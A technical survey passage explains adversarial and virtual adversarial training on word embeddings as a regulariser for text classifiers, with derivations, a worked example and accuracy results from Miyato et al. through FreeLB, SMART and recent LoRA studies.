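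Both stages of training also use dropout on the embeddings, a standard regulariser that sets randomly chosen numbers to zero at each training step. In the language model it zeroes half of them. Google's released code for the network's layers, *research/adversarial_text/layers.py* (2017), drops the same positions from every word in a document, which slightly improves performance according to a comment in the code. Miyato and colleagues found that computing the perturbation after dropout worked best. The perturbation can therefore change numbers that dropout has just set to zero.

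### Normalised embeddings

Word embeddings are learned, unlike image pixels, so training can weaken a perturbation of fixed size by making the embeddings larger. Suppose training multiplies every embedding by 100 and divides the weights of the next layer by 100. The classifier's answers stay the same, but a perturbation of length 5 has only a hundredth of its former effect. Training could therefore lower the adversarial loss without making the classifier any smoother. Goodfellow and colleagues met the same problem in 2014 when they perturbed hidden layers. If the units had no upper limit, their outputs became very large, so the researchers advised perturbing the input instead.

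Miyato and colleagues prevent this by normalising the embeddings. They replace the embedding $v_k$ of word $k$ with

$$\bar v_k = \frac{v_k - \mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}, \qquad \mathrm{E}(v) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} f_j v_j, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(v) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} f_j \big(v_j - \mathrm{E}(v)\big)^2,$$

where $K$ is the number of words in the vocabulary and $f_j$ is the frequency of word $j$ in the training documents. The released code applies the formula to each dimension of the embedding separately.

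In a one-dimensional example with a vocabulary of two words, the common word makes up 80% of the text and has the value 0, and the rare word makes up 20% and has the value 5. The mean is 1 and the variance is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 16 = 4$, so the normalised values are $-0.5$ and 2. If training multiplies the original values by 100, the mean becomes 100 and the standard deviation 200, but the normalised values are still $-0.5$ and 2. Normalisation by itself had little effect on accuracy. Without adversarial training, the IMDB error was 7.33% with unnormalised embeddings and 7.39% with normalised ones.

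Normalisation also gives the budget a definite scale. Each dimension has a variance of 1 across the running text, so a typical IMDB embedding has length $\sqrt{256} = 16$, and two unrelated words are about 22.6 apart. An average review has 239 words, so its embeddings contain 61,184 numbers, with a combined length of about 247. Miyato and colleagues found that a budget of 5 worked very well on IMDB. Ignoring dropout, that is about 2% of the combined length for an average review, and less than a quarter of the distance between two unrelated words even if the whole budget is applied to one word.

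### The adversarial loss

Let $s$ be the normalised embeddings of a document's $T$ words, joined end to end into one long vector of $TD$ numbers, where $D$ is the size of each embedding. The adversarial perturbation is

$$r_{\text{adv}} = -\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_s \log p(y \mid s; \hat\theta).$$

This is the single $\ell_2$ step of the 2014 method. The minus sign is there because the attack lowers the probability of the correct label $y$. The adversarial loss is the average cross-entropy on the $N$ labelled documents after the perturbation,

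$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y_n \mid s_n + r_{\text{adv},n}; \theta).$$

Training minimises the sum of this loss and the ordinary cross-entropy. This sum is twice the 2014 objective with $\alpha = 0.5$.

The budget applies to the document as a whole. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2018) writes the method out word by word, showing that each word gets a share of the budget in proportion to the length of its gradient. The words that most affect the answer move furthest. If a three-word text has gradients of length 0, 0.3 and 0.4, the combined length is 0.5, and a budget of 5 moves the words by 0, 3 and 4. Each word also moves less in a longer document. Spread evenly, a budget of 5 moves each word of a 239-word review by 0.32 and each word of a 20-word snippet by 1.12. In documents of more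 than 800 words, Miyato and colleagues perturbed only the first and last 400.

The hat on $\hat\theta$ marks a copy of the current weights that training treats as constant. The perturbation depends on the weights, but the weight update ignores this dependence, as in PGD training. Danskin's theorem partly justifies this for PGD but gives little support for a single step, which may be far from the maximum, so the justification here is experimental. Goodfellow and colleagues found a much weaker regularising effect when the weight gradient accounted for how the perturbation changes with the weights.

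### Virtual adversarial training

Virtual adversarial training, the variant that can use unlabelled documents, comes from earlier work on images. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, measured the change in a network's prediction by the KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}[p \,\|\, q] = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

which is zero when the distributions $p$ and $q$ are identical and positive otherwise. For a document $s$ and a perturbation $r$, let

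$$\Delta(r) = \mathrm{KL}\big[p(\cdot \mid s;\hat\theta)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot \mid s+r;\hat\theta)\big].$$

The virtual adversarial perturbation $r_{\text{v-adv}}$ is the $r$ of length at most $\epsilon$ that makes $\Delta(r)$ largest. The definition uses the network's current probabilities in place of a label, which is why the method is called "virtual".

One gradient step from the original document doesn't work here. $\Delta$ is zero at $r = 0$ and can't be negative, so $r = 0$ is a minimum and the gradient there is zero. The leading term in the expansion is therefore the second-order one,

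$$\Delta(r) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^{\top} H r,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Delta$ at $r = 0$. An eigenvector of $H$ is a direction that multiplication by $H$ stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. Among all perturbations of length $\epsilon$, the approximation is largest along the eigenvector $u_1$ with the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_1$, where it equals $\tfrac12 \epsilon^2 \lambda_1$.

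For an average IMDB review, $H$ would have about 3.7 billion entries, far too many to compute at every training step. Power iteration finds $u_1$ without computing them. It starts from a random unit vector $d$, which is a mixture $c_1 u_1 + c_2 u_2 + \dots$ of the eigenvectors. Multiplying $d$ by $H$ gives $\lambda_1 c_1 u_1 + \lambda_2 c_2 u_2 + \dots$, so the share of $u_1$ grows. Repeating the multiplication and rescaling $d$ to length 1 each time brings $d$ ever closer to $u_1$, unless the starting vector was perpendicular to it.

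The product $Hd$ is the rate at which the gradient of $\Delta$ changes along $d$, so two gradients a small distance $\xi$ apart are enough to estimate it:

$$Hd \approx \frac{\nabla\Delta(\xi d) - \nabla\Delta(0)}{\xi} = \frac{\nabla\Delta(\xi d)}{\xi}.$$

The gradient at zero drops out because it is zero, and the division by $\xi$ doesn't matter because the method rescales the result anyway. A single power step therefore needs only one gradient, at a point slightly displaced from the document in a random direction:

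$$r_{\text{v-adv}} \approx \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_r \Delta(r)\big|_{r=\xi d}.$$

The text method stops after this one step. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) tried more steps in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, which gives the fullest account of the derivation. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images, the test error was 14.18% with one step, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. They inferred that $\lambda_1$ was much larger than the next eigenvalue, and warned that other data or networks might need more steps.

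### The combined objective

The virtual adversarial loss averages the divergence over all $N'$ documents, labelled and unlabelled, and training adds it to the ordinary loss on the $N$ labelled ones:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(y_n \mid s_n;\theta) \;+\; \frac{1}{N'}\sum_{n'=1}^{N'} \mathrm{KL}\big[p(\cdot\mid s_{n'};\hat\theta)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\mid s_{n'}+r_{\text{v-adv},n'};\theta)\big].$$

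The labelled term is necessary because a classifier that gives every document the same probabilities has a virtual adversarial loss of zero. Miyato and colleagues also tested adding $L_{\text{adv}}$ as a third term.

The virtual term computes the prediction on the original document with the constant weights $\hat\theta$, so this prediction is a fixed target and the gradient passes only through the prediction on the perturbed document. In their 2015 experiments, Miyato and colleagues found that fixing the target improved accuracy on new data. They found that ignoring how the perturbation depends on the weights also helped, because the derivative of the perturbation was very erratic. TRADES later used a similar KL term for labelled images.

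One pass through the training loop, with both kinds of perturbation, goes as follows.

```
start from the language model's embeddings and LSTM weights
repeat
    take a batch of labelled documents, and a batch from all documents
    look up the normalised embeddings s and apply dropout

    labelled batch:
        A ← −log p(y | s; θ)
        g ← gradient of A with respect to s
        r ← ε · g / ‖g‖                       (held constant)
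        B ← −log p(y | s + r; θ)

    batch from all documents:
        p ← p(· | s; θ)                       (held constant)
        d ← small random vector
        g ← gradient of KL[p ‖ p(· | s + d; θ)] with respect to d
        r ← ε · g / ‖g‖                       (held constant)
        C ← KL[p ‖ p(· | s + r; θ)]

    change θ to lower the average of A + B + C
```

Leaving out $C$ gives adversarial training, and leaving out $B$ gives virtual adversarial training. At each step on the collection with nearly eight million unlabelled reviews, Miyato and colleagues used 64 labelled documents for the losses $A$ and $B$ and 512 documents for $C$. According to the 2017 paper, virtual adversarial training takes at most three times the computation of ordinary training.

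That paper also multiplies the virtual loss by a coefficient $\alpha$. When $\epsilon$ is small, the penalty is about $\tfrac12\alpha\epsilon^2$ times the average of $\lambda_1$, so doubling $\epsilon$ has the same effect as quadrupling $\alpha$, and there is little point in tuning both. The text method tunes only $\epsilon$ and the dropout rate.

Miyato and colleagues showed what the unlabelled data contribute by training a small network on points in a plane, eight labelled and 1,000 unlabelled. Early in training, the boundary between the classes cut through groups of unlabelled points, where the virtual loss was high. Training then pushed the boundary away from these points, and the network gave each group the label of the labelled points near it. The method therefore assumes that inputs close together usually share a label and that the network's current predictions are roughly right. When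 the network misclassifies a document, training on the virtual loss pushes it towards giving the same wrong answer more consistently.

### A worked example

For a logistic classifier, we can do the whole calculation by hand. Let the probability of label 1 be $\sigma(w\cdot x + b)$ with weights $w = (3,4)$, and suppose it equals 0.8 for some input. The budget is 0.1. If a perturbation $r$ changes the probability from $p$ to $q$, the gradient of the KL divergence is

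$$\nabla\Delta(r) = (q-p)\,w.$$

At $r = 0$ the probabilities are equal and the gradient is zero, as in the general case. Any nonzero gradient is parallel to the weights. Starting in the direction $d = (1,0)$ raises the probability slightly, so $q - p$ is positive and the gradient points along $(3,4)$. Rescaling the gradient to length 0.1 gives $r = (0.06, 0.08)$. Any other starting direction leads to this perturbation or its opposite, unless it is perpendicular to the weights.

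The matrix of second derivatives confirms that this is the worst direction:

$$H = p(1-p)\,ww^{\top} = 0.16\begin{pmatrix} 9 & 12\\ 12 & 16\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.44 & 1.92\\ 1.92 & 2.56\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its largest eigenvalue is $0.16 \times 25 = 4$, with eigenvector $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the other eigenvalue is 0. The predicted divergence is $\tfrac12 \times 0.1^2 \times 4 = 0.02$. The table gives the exact divergence for four perturbations of length 0.1.

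| Perturbation | New probability of label 1 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| (0.06, 0.08) | 0.868 | 0.018 |
| (−0.06, −0.08) | 0.708 | 0.022 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.844 | 0.007 |
| (0.08, −0.06) | 0.800 | 0 |

A perturbation that makes the classifier less certain does slightly more harm than its opposite, but the two are equally harmful under the second-order approximation, and one power step picks between them by chance. If the correct label is 1, the ordinary adversarial perturbation is always $(-0.06, -0.08)$, because the label determines its sign.

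The same relation holds for a deep network with two labels, such as a classifier of positive and negative reviews. There $H$ equals $p(1-p)$ times $\nabla z\,\nabla z^{\top}$, where $z$ is the network's score for label 1 before it is converted into a probability. This matrix has only one non-zero eigenvalue, so for a small displacement $\xi$, one power step finds the worst direction almost exactly. This direction lies on the same line as the adversarial perturbation. With the same budget, the two methods then use either the same perturbation or opposite ones, and virtual adversarial training mainly adds the use of unlabelled documents. With more labels, $H$ can have several non-zero eigenvalues, up to 54 for the 55 topics in the Reuters news articles that Miyato and colleagues also used, and one step only approximates the worst direction.

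In general, the logistic penalty is about $\tfrac12\, p(1-p)\,\epsilon^2\|w\|_2^2$, a formula from the 2015 paper. Training can reduce it by shrinking the weights, as ordinary weight decay does, or by making the prediction more certain. With the same weights and budget, the penalty is 0.031 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.001 at 0.99. Inputs near the boundary have uncertain predictions and therefore large penalties, which is why the method moves the boundary away from the data. The 2017 paper strengthened this effect on images by adding an entropy minimisation term, which directly rewards certainty. *Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function* did the same for text, adding the term to the adversarial and virtual adversarial losses. That paper also reports that a simple bidirectional LSTM can compete with more complex approaches, even when trained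 on cross-entropy alone.

### Why random noise regularises less

Adding random noise to the input is an older way to make a classifier smoother, and Miyato and colleagues call it a common misconception that adversarial training amounts to the same thing. The difference depends on the number of dimensions. Let $v$ be a random direction of length 1 in $n$ dimensions. Its squared entries add up to 1, and no entry is special, so each has an average of $1/n$. The entries are also uncorrelated, so a linear score with weights $w$ changes by an average squared amount of

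$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot v)^2\big] = \frac{\|w\|_2^2}{n}.$$

A step of length 1 along the weights changes the score by $\|w\|_2$, so the squared change is $\|w\|_2^2$. Random noise of the same length in $n$ dimensions produces an average squared change of $\|w\|_2^2/n$. In the two-dimensional worked example, the noise produces an average divergence of about 0.01, compared with 0.02 for the step along the weights.

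An average IMDB review, once embedded, has 61,184 dimensions. For noise to have the same squared effect as an adversarial perturbation of length 5, it would need to be about 247 times as long. Noise of that size would be roughly five times the length of the review's own embeddings and would overwhelm the text. Because noise also has no preferred sign, it often lowers the loss, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, and the network then learns from an easier example instead of a harder one.

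The calculation assumes a linear score. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that linear classifiers are more robust to random noise than to adversarial perturbations by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extended this to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary is not too curved, and found that their estimates closely matched the behaviour of deep image networks. They also studied partly random perturbations, which are optimised within a random subspace. When that subspace has 1% of the dimensions, the smallest perturbation that changes the label is only about ten times as long as the smallest in the full space.

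In the 2017 paper's experiments on MNIST, noise did worse than virtual adversarial training even when the noise penalty had its best coefficient, which was 7. Noise made the training gradient up to three times as variable as virtual adversarial perturbations did, so Miyato and colleagues averaged nine random perturbations per update in this comparison to cancel the difference. They attribute the result to what each method penalises. Virtual adversarial training penalises the largest eigenvalue of $H$, while noise penalises the sum of all of them, including those for directions that were already smooth.

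That explanation can't cover classifiers with two labels, where $H$ has only one non-zero eigenvalue, so the sum of the eigenvalues equals the largest. For very small perturbations, a large enough coefficient on the random-noise penalty would make the two penalties equal on average. The remaining difference must come from larger perturbations, for which the second-order approximation fails. An adversarial perturbation of length 5 may change the prediction a lot, and the loss then reflects the network's behaviour well away from the document. Random noise of that length barely changes the prediction, so it gives information only about the network's slope at the document.

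On MNIST images in 2015, the test error was 1.11% with ordinary training, 0.84% with random perturbations, 0.71% with $\ell_2$ adversarial training and 0.64% with virtual adversarial training. Every adversarial variant also did better than random noise on text.

### Why the method is not a defence

Miyato and colleagues offered the method only as a regulariser, since a perturbed embedding corresponds to no word. Accordingly, they chose the budget by accuracy on held-out documents, whereas a defence needs a budget that matches what an attacker might do. A budget chosen for accuracy can be far too large for a stealthy attack. In the 2017 experiments, the budget that gave the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 left the perturbed images almost totally corrupted. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of a software library for attacks and defences, likewise notes that the virtual method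 is intended only to make the trained model smoother, not to cause misclassification.

Sato and colleagues tested whether the perturbations could be interpreted as word substitutions. For each word in a text, they found the vocabulary word that lay closest to the direction of the perturbation. The resulting substitutions made no sense, with one perturbation pointing from the end-of-document marker towards "Analyze" and another from "practise" towards "UNFORTUNETELY". The perturbations barely lined up with any real word, which is consistent with an embedding space of a few hundred dimensions, where many directions don't point near any word.

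They then restricted each perturbation to combinations of the directions towards the ten nearest words. This made the perturbations readable, and in one positive review the strongest perturbation pointed from "better" to "worse". Actually replacing "better" with "worse" would change the label a reader gives the review, so the substitution is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. The network still trains on the original label, which is reasonable only because the perturbation stops well short of "worse".

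## What embedding perturbations do for accuracy on ordinary text

### The 2016 experiments

Miyato and colleagues measured their regulariser's effect on clean accuracy using five text datasets. IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes contain positive and negative film reviews, and Elec contains positive and negative reviews of electronic products. DBpedia contains Wikipedia pages in 14 categories, and RCV1 contains Reuters articles on 55 topics.

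| Collection | Labelled training texts | Unlabelled texts | Test texts | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 25,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 239 |
| Elec | 24,792 | 197,025 | 24,897 | 110 |
| RCV1 | 15,564 | 668,640 | 49,838 | 153 |
| DBpedia | 560,000 | none | 70,000 | 49 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 9,596 | 7,911,684 | 1,066 | 20 |

The baseline was the same LSTM with language-model pretraining and dropout on the embeddings, so any improvement over it is beyond what those two methods achieve. In two control experiments, Miyato and colleagues replaced the adversarial perturbations with Gaussian noise, once on the labelled documents alone and once on all documents. The table gives the percentage of test texts that each network misclassified.

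| Training | IMDB | Elec | RCV1 | DBpedia | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.39 | 6.24 | 7.40 | 0.90 | 17.9 |
| Noise, labelled texts | 7.20 | – | – | 0.85 | – |
| Noise, all texts | 6.78 | – | – | – | – |
| Adversarial | 6.21 | 5.61 | 7.12 | 0.79 | 16.8 |
| Virtual adversarial | 5.91 | 5.54 | 7.05 | 0.76 | 19.1 |
| Both | 6.09 | 5.40 | 6.97 | – | 16.6 |

On IMDB, virtual adversarial training made 370 fewer errors than the baseline's roughly 1,850, matching the best earlier result, an error rate of 5.94% from a more complicated bidirectional network. Adding noise to all 75,000 documents achieved about 40% of that improvement, so a good part of it comes from making predictions stable on unlabelled text, whatever the direction of the perturbation. But the direction clearly matters too, because adversarial training used only the 25,000 labelled reviews and still made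 about 140 fewer errors than noise did.

The gains elsewhere were smaller. On DBpedia, virtual adversarial training reduced the number of errors by about 100 in 70,000 pages, without using any unlabelled text. Miyato and colleagues don't report how much results varied between training runs for these four collections, so differences of about a tenth of a point between the adversarial methods are weak evidence that one is better than another.

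The unlabelled documents also delayed overfitting. On IMDB, test loss began to rise late in training for the baseline and for adversarial training, but stayed low for virtual adversarial training. Adversarial training perturbed only the labelled reviews, so the model eventually overfitted to those reviews even in its resistance to perturbations.

### The failure on Rotten Tomatoes

On Rotten Tomatoes, virtual adversarial training alone raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%, or by about 13 snippets in a test set of 1,066. Miyato and colleagues averaged over five random splits of the data, so an unlucky test set probably doesn't explain the increase. They suspected that the loss on unlabelled text had overwhelmed the loss on the few, very short labelled snippets, so that the network favoured stable answers over correct ones. The combined method adds a second loss that uses the labels, and its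 lower error of 16.6% fits this explanation. The unlabelled texts may also have been a poor match, since Rotten Tomatoes has none of its own and Miyato and colleagues used short film reviews from Amazon instead.

The failure isn't inherent in the method, however. When Sato and colleagues re-implemented virtual adversarial training in 2018, it lowered the Rotten Tomatoes error from 17.36% to 14.26%, compared with 15.84% for adversarial training. One difference is that they kept the version of the network that did best on held-out snippets, whereas Miyato and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps. If the unlabelled loss gradually pulls the network away from the right answers, keeping an earlier version would limit the damage, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

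The re-implementation confirmed the gains on IMDB, where the error rate was 7.05% for the baseline, 6.12% with adversarial training and 5.69% with virtual adversarial training. There was almost no gain on DBpedia, where the error rate fell from 0.94% to 0.92% with adversarial training and 0.91% with virtual adversarial training.

### "Good" and "bad" move apart

Pretraining leaves the embeddings of "good" and "bad" close together. "Bad" was still the third-nearest neighbour of "good" after ordinary training on IMDB. It was the sixth-nearest after training with noise, the 19th after adversarial training and the 21st after virtual adversarial training. "Good" also fell from fourth to 36th among the neighbours of "bad".

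Miyato and colleagues explain that adversarial training prevents a small change from inverting the meaning of a sentence. If the embeddings of "bad" and "good" are close, a small perturbation can turn a favourable review into something like an unfavourable one, and the loss under perturbation is high. Training can lower that loss by moving the two words apart. It also separated words that differ only in strength: under virtual adversarial training, "good" fell from third to 15th among the neighbours of "great". These observations cover only three words and don't establish that better embeddings caused the better accuracy.

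### Perturbations that point towards real words

Sato and colleagues also measured accuracy when the perturbations may point only towards each word's ten nearest neighbours. If $d_k$ is the direction to the $k$-th neighbour, scaled to length 1, the perturbation of a word is the weighted sum

$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{10} \alpha_k d_k .$$

The attack sets the weights $\alpha_k$ for the whole text with one gradient step, as the original method does for $r$. The gradient with respect to $\alpha_k$ measures how fast the loss rises as the word moves towards neighbour $k$, so the neighbours with the largest weights are the most harmful substitutions.

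Accuracy mostly held or improved under this restriction. The IMDB error was 6.08%, compared with 6.12% for unrestricted adversarial training, and the Rotten Tomatoes error fell from 15.84% to 14.24%. DBpedia was an exception, with an error of 0.99%, slightly worse than the baseline. Moving towards a randomly chosen neighbour gave an error of 6.69% on IMDB, almost the same as random noise, so the perturbation has to point towards words that raise the loss, not just any word.

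The weights can also suggest real attacks. In one scathing review, replacing "this sorry movie" with "that sorry movie" changed the network's prediction from negative to positive.

### FreeLB

By 2019, most work on text classification had moved from LSTMs to pretrained transformers. Each layer of a transformer updates every word's vector using the vectors of the other words in the text. Google pretrained BERT, released in 2018, by training it to predict hidden words in a large body of unlabelled text. Practitioners fine-tune it as a classifier by replacing its last layer and continuing training on labelled examples. Facebook's RoBERTa has the same basic design but more thorough pretraining.

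*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, September 2019) applied PGD to the embeddings of these models to improve accuracy. PGD training updates the weights using only the last of its $K$ perturbations. Backpropagation can also compute the weight gradients at the earlier steps with almost no extra computation, so FreeLB accumulates them and uses them in the update.

```
for each batch of texts with embeddings s and labels y
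    δ ← small random vector
    G ← 0
    repeat K times
        compute the loss L(θ, s + δ, y) and backpropagate
        G ← G + (1/K) · gradient with respect to θ
        g ← gradient with respect to δ
        δ ← δ + α · g / ‖g‖
        if δ is longer than ε, shrink it to length ε
    θ ← θ − η · G
```

The update therefore averages over $K$ versions of each text, from a nearly clean one to a strongly perturbed one, as if the batch were $K$ times larger. FreeLB keeps the weights fixed until the attack ends, unlike the scheme of Shafahi and colleagues.

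Dropout disables a different random part of the network at each step, so the network would change during the attack. Zhu and colleagues therefore kept the same part disabled throughout the attack on a batch. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical, this raised RoBERTa's median score from 69.3 to 71.1. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 67.6.

On GLUE, a benchmark of nine language tasks, FreeLB raised the overall test score of BERT-base, the smaller of BERT's two main versions, from 78.3 to 79.4. For ensembles, which combine the answers of several RoBERTa-large models, the score rose only from 88.5 to 88.8.

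Zhu and colleagues linked the gain to smoothness, since FreeLB reduced the largest rise in loss that a strong PGD attack could cause near a text. Their measurements only partly support this. On CoLA, the PGD-trained model had a median rise in loss about 20 times the ordinary model's, yet scored higher, 70.8 against 69.9. On MRPC, a paraphrase task, the FreeLB model was smoother than the ordinary one but slightly less accurate.

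### SMART

Two months later, Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, returned to the idea behind virtual adversarial training. They worried that a huge pretrained model would overfit a small labelled set, and added two penalties to the fine-tuning loss. Both use a symmetric version of the KL divergence, $D(p,q) = \mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,q] + \mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p]$. For a text with embeddings $s$ and label $y$, the loss is

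$$-\log p(y\mid s;\theta) \;+\; \lambda \max_{\|r\|_\infty\le\epsilon} D\big(p(\cdot\mid s+r;\theta),\,p(\cdot\mid s;\theta)\big) \;+\; \mu\, D\big(p(\cdot\mid s;\theta),\,p(\cdot\mid s;\tilde\theta)\big).$$

The $\lambda$ term is close to the virtual adversarial loss, but it uses an $\ell_\infty$ budget and only the task's labelled texts. The attack starts from a tiny random displacement, takes one gradient step and clips the result to the budget. The $\mu$ term limits how fast the model changes by penalising updates that move its predictions far from those made with $\tilde\theta$, a running average of earlier weights.

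The table gives scores on the GLUE development sets, which experimenters can compute themselves. In RTE and MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in SST-2 it judges whether a sentence from a film review is favourable. Zhu and colleagues also applied FreeLB to ALBERT, another pretrained transformer.

| Model and fine-tuning | RTE | CoLA | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
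| *Training examples* | *2,500* | *8,500* | *67,000* | *393,000* |
| BERT-base, ordinary | 63.5 | 54.7 | 92.9 | 84.5 |
| BERT-base, SMART | 71.2 | 59.1 | 93.0 | 85.6 |
| RoBERTa-large, ordinary | 86.6 | 68.0 | 96.4 | 90.2 |
| RoBERTa-large, PGD | 87.4 | 69.7 | 96.4 | 90.5 |
| RoBERTa-large, FreeLB | 88.1 | 71.1 | 96.8 | 90.6 |
| RoBERTa-large, SMART | 92.0 | 70.6 | 96.9 | 91.1 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge, ordinary | 89.2 | 71.4 | 96.9 | 90.8 |
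| ALBERT-xxlarge, FreeLB | 89.9 | 73.1 | 97.0 | 90.9 |

The gains are largest on the two small tasks, RTE and CoLA, where overfitting is most likely. On tasks with tens or hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, the gains are about a point or less. Plain PGD gave RoBERTa roughly half of FreeLB's improvement on RTE and CoLA.

To measure what each of SMART's two penalties contributes, Jiang and colleagues removed them in turn from the BERT-base version. On MNLI, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 84.8% without the adversarial penalty and to 85.4% without the limit on updates, so the adversarial penalty accounted for most of the gain. On RTE, where SMART improved BERT the most, either penalty alone was enough for nearly all of the gain. The model without the adversarial penalty still reached 70.8%, keeping 7.3 of the 7.7 points gained.

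### Random noise and better fine-tuning

Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, removed the attack from SMART. They kept the symmetric KL penalty but computed it between the predictions on the text with and without random noise. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, each update takes the compute of three forward passes in ordinary fine-tuning, six in SMART with one attack step, and four in the noise method.

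With RoBERTa-large, the noise method's best run out of ten scored 71.2 on CoLA and 97.0 on SST-2, while the published SMART scores were 70.6 and 96.9. Taking the best of ten runs somewhat inflates a method's scores, but these results don't show the clear advantage that adversarial perturbations had over noise in 2016.

Aghajanyan and colleagues also improved the ordinary baseline by training for longer and correcting a known flaw in the usual optimiser settings. Its median score rose from 66.2 to 68.4 on CoLA, still well below FreeLB's 71.1, and from 96.4 to 96.9 on SST-2, as good as either adversarial method. Some of the gains reported in 2019 therefore came from comparison with fine-tuning that had stopped too early.

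Aghajanyan et al. propose that fine-tuning damages the general-purpose features a model learned in pretraining, which they call representational collapse. To measure this, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, froze it, and trained a single linear layer on top for each of six other tasks. Features from ordinary fine-tuning worked worst on these tasks, those from the noise methods worked best, and SMART's fell in between. If this explanation is right, adversarial training helps a pretrained model largely by keeping it close to its pretrained state, which other penalties can do with less computation. It would also explain why SMART's limit on updates was nearly sufficient for RTE.

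### Changing embeddings or changing words

Training on perturbed embeddings and training on texts with substituted words have opposite effects on clean accuracy. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues compared the two on a small version of BERT in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (2022). They fine-tuned the model on IMDB or on Rotten Tomatoes snippets, and also tested it on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses. Their version of virtual adversarial training uses several gradient steps.

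| Training | IMDB | IMDB model on Yelp | Rotten Tomatoes | Rotten Tomatoes model on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.49% | 91.24% | 85.27% | 87.06% |
| PGD on embeddings | 93.80% | 92.11% | 86.59% | 88.16% |
| Virtual adversarial, on embeddings | 93.24% | 92.09% | 86.49% | 81.80% |
| Synonym substitution (A2T) | 92.59% | 89.97% | 83.58% | 83.62% |

PGD on embeddings improved all four figures. The virtual adversarial variant was less dependable and lost more than five points in one of the transfers to Yelp. Two other word-substitution methods also lowered accuracy in every column. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that substituting a word can change what the text means while the training label stays the same, so the network learns from wrong labels. A small shift in an embedding is less likely to cause this problem. Substitution is also slower because it has to search through many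 candidate words. Fine-tuning on IMDB took 1,600 minutes with A2T, 158 with PGD on embeddings and 79 without either. However, substitution protects better against attackers who substitute words, which is the subject of the next section.

The 2016 experiments and FreeLB had already shown that embedding perturbations improve language models on ordinary text when Altinisik and colleagues reported the same result, believing they were the first. They explain the gain by arguing that the perturbations produce more specialised neurons. In models trained to label parts of speech, the neurons most associated with adjectives matched actual adjectives 60% of the time after PGD training, up from 13%. For past-tense verbs, the match fell from 100% to zero, based on only five words, so this evidence is weak.

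### Few labels and few trainable weights

Recent work has concentrated on cases where labels are scarce or where training all the weights takes too many resources. The most common way to train fewer weights is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W$, adds the product $AB$ of two thin matrices to it, and trains only $A$ and $B$. For a 768 by 768 matrix and a rank of 12, LoRA trains 18,432 numbers instead of 589,824.

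In *Small Data, Big Noise* (June 2026), Cohen, Simai and Shaham combined such methods with FGSM on the embeddings. After three ordinary epochs, they trained only on perturbed texts. The table shows the accuracy of BERT-base with LoRA on IMDB and on Banking77, a collection of bank customers' questions with 77 labels.

| Share of training data | Banking77, ordinary | Banking77, FGSM | IMDB, ordinary | IMDB, FGSM |
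|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 91.6% | 91.8% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| 20% | 82.5% | 84.8% | 86.2% | 86.6% |
| 10% | 66.4% | 72.9% | 85.5% | 86.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 43.3% | 84.6% | 85.2% |

On Banking77, the gain grows from 0.2 to 7 points as the training set shrinks. On IMDB it stays near half a point, perhaps because even 5% of IMDB has about 600 reviews per label, compared with six or seven questions per label for Banking77.

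With DeBERTa, a later pretrained transformer, and 5% of Banking77, the gain was 23.6 points for LoRA but only 1.3 points when training changed all the weights. Cohen and colleagues think that a small set of trainable weights makes the adversarial signal more focused, while a full model can overfit the perturbed examples. But they used one learning rate and a similar number of epochs throughout, so training on 5% of the data allowed at most about 370 weight updates, against some 7,200 for the full set. A LoRA model with 36% accuracy may not have finished learning, and part of the gain may come from faster learning. Training the ordinary models until they stopped improving would show whether it does.

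Accuracy is also sensitive to the perturbation budget. With 1,000 Banking77 examples, it was 72.9% at a budget of 0.0001, 63.0% at 0.001 and 4.4% at 0.01. Perturbations may make little difference even when data are scarce. On BLESS, a task about relations between pairs of words, accuracy with 1,000 training examples was 89.81% without perturbations and 89.83% with them.

The older methods FreeLB and SMART gave mixed results when Cohen and colleagues used them to train models that generate text answers. With 200 training examples from the question-answering collection SQuAD, a small Llama model answered 58.9% of questions exactly right after ordinary LoRA training, 57.0% with FreeLB and 52.6% with SMART. On questions about tweets, FreeLB raised a larger Llama model's score from 68.1 to 76.6, while SMART lowered it to 66.7.

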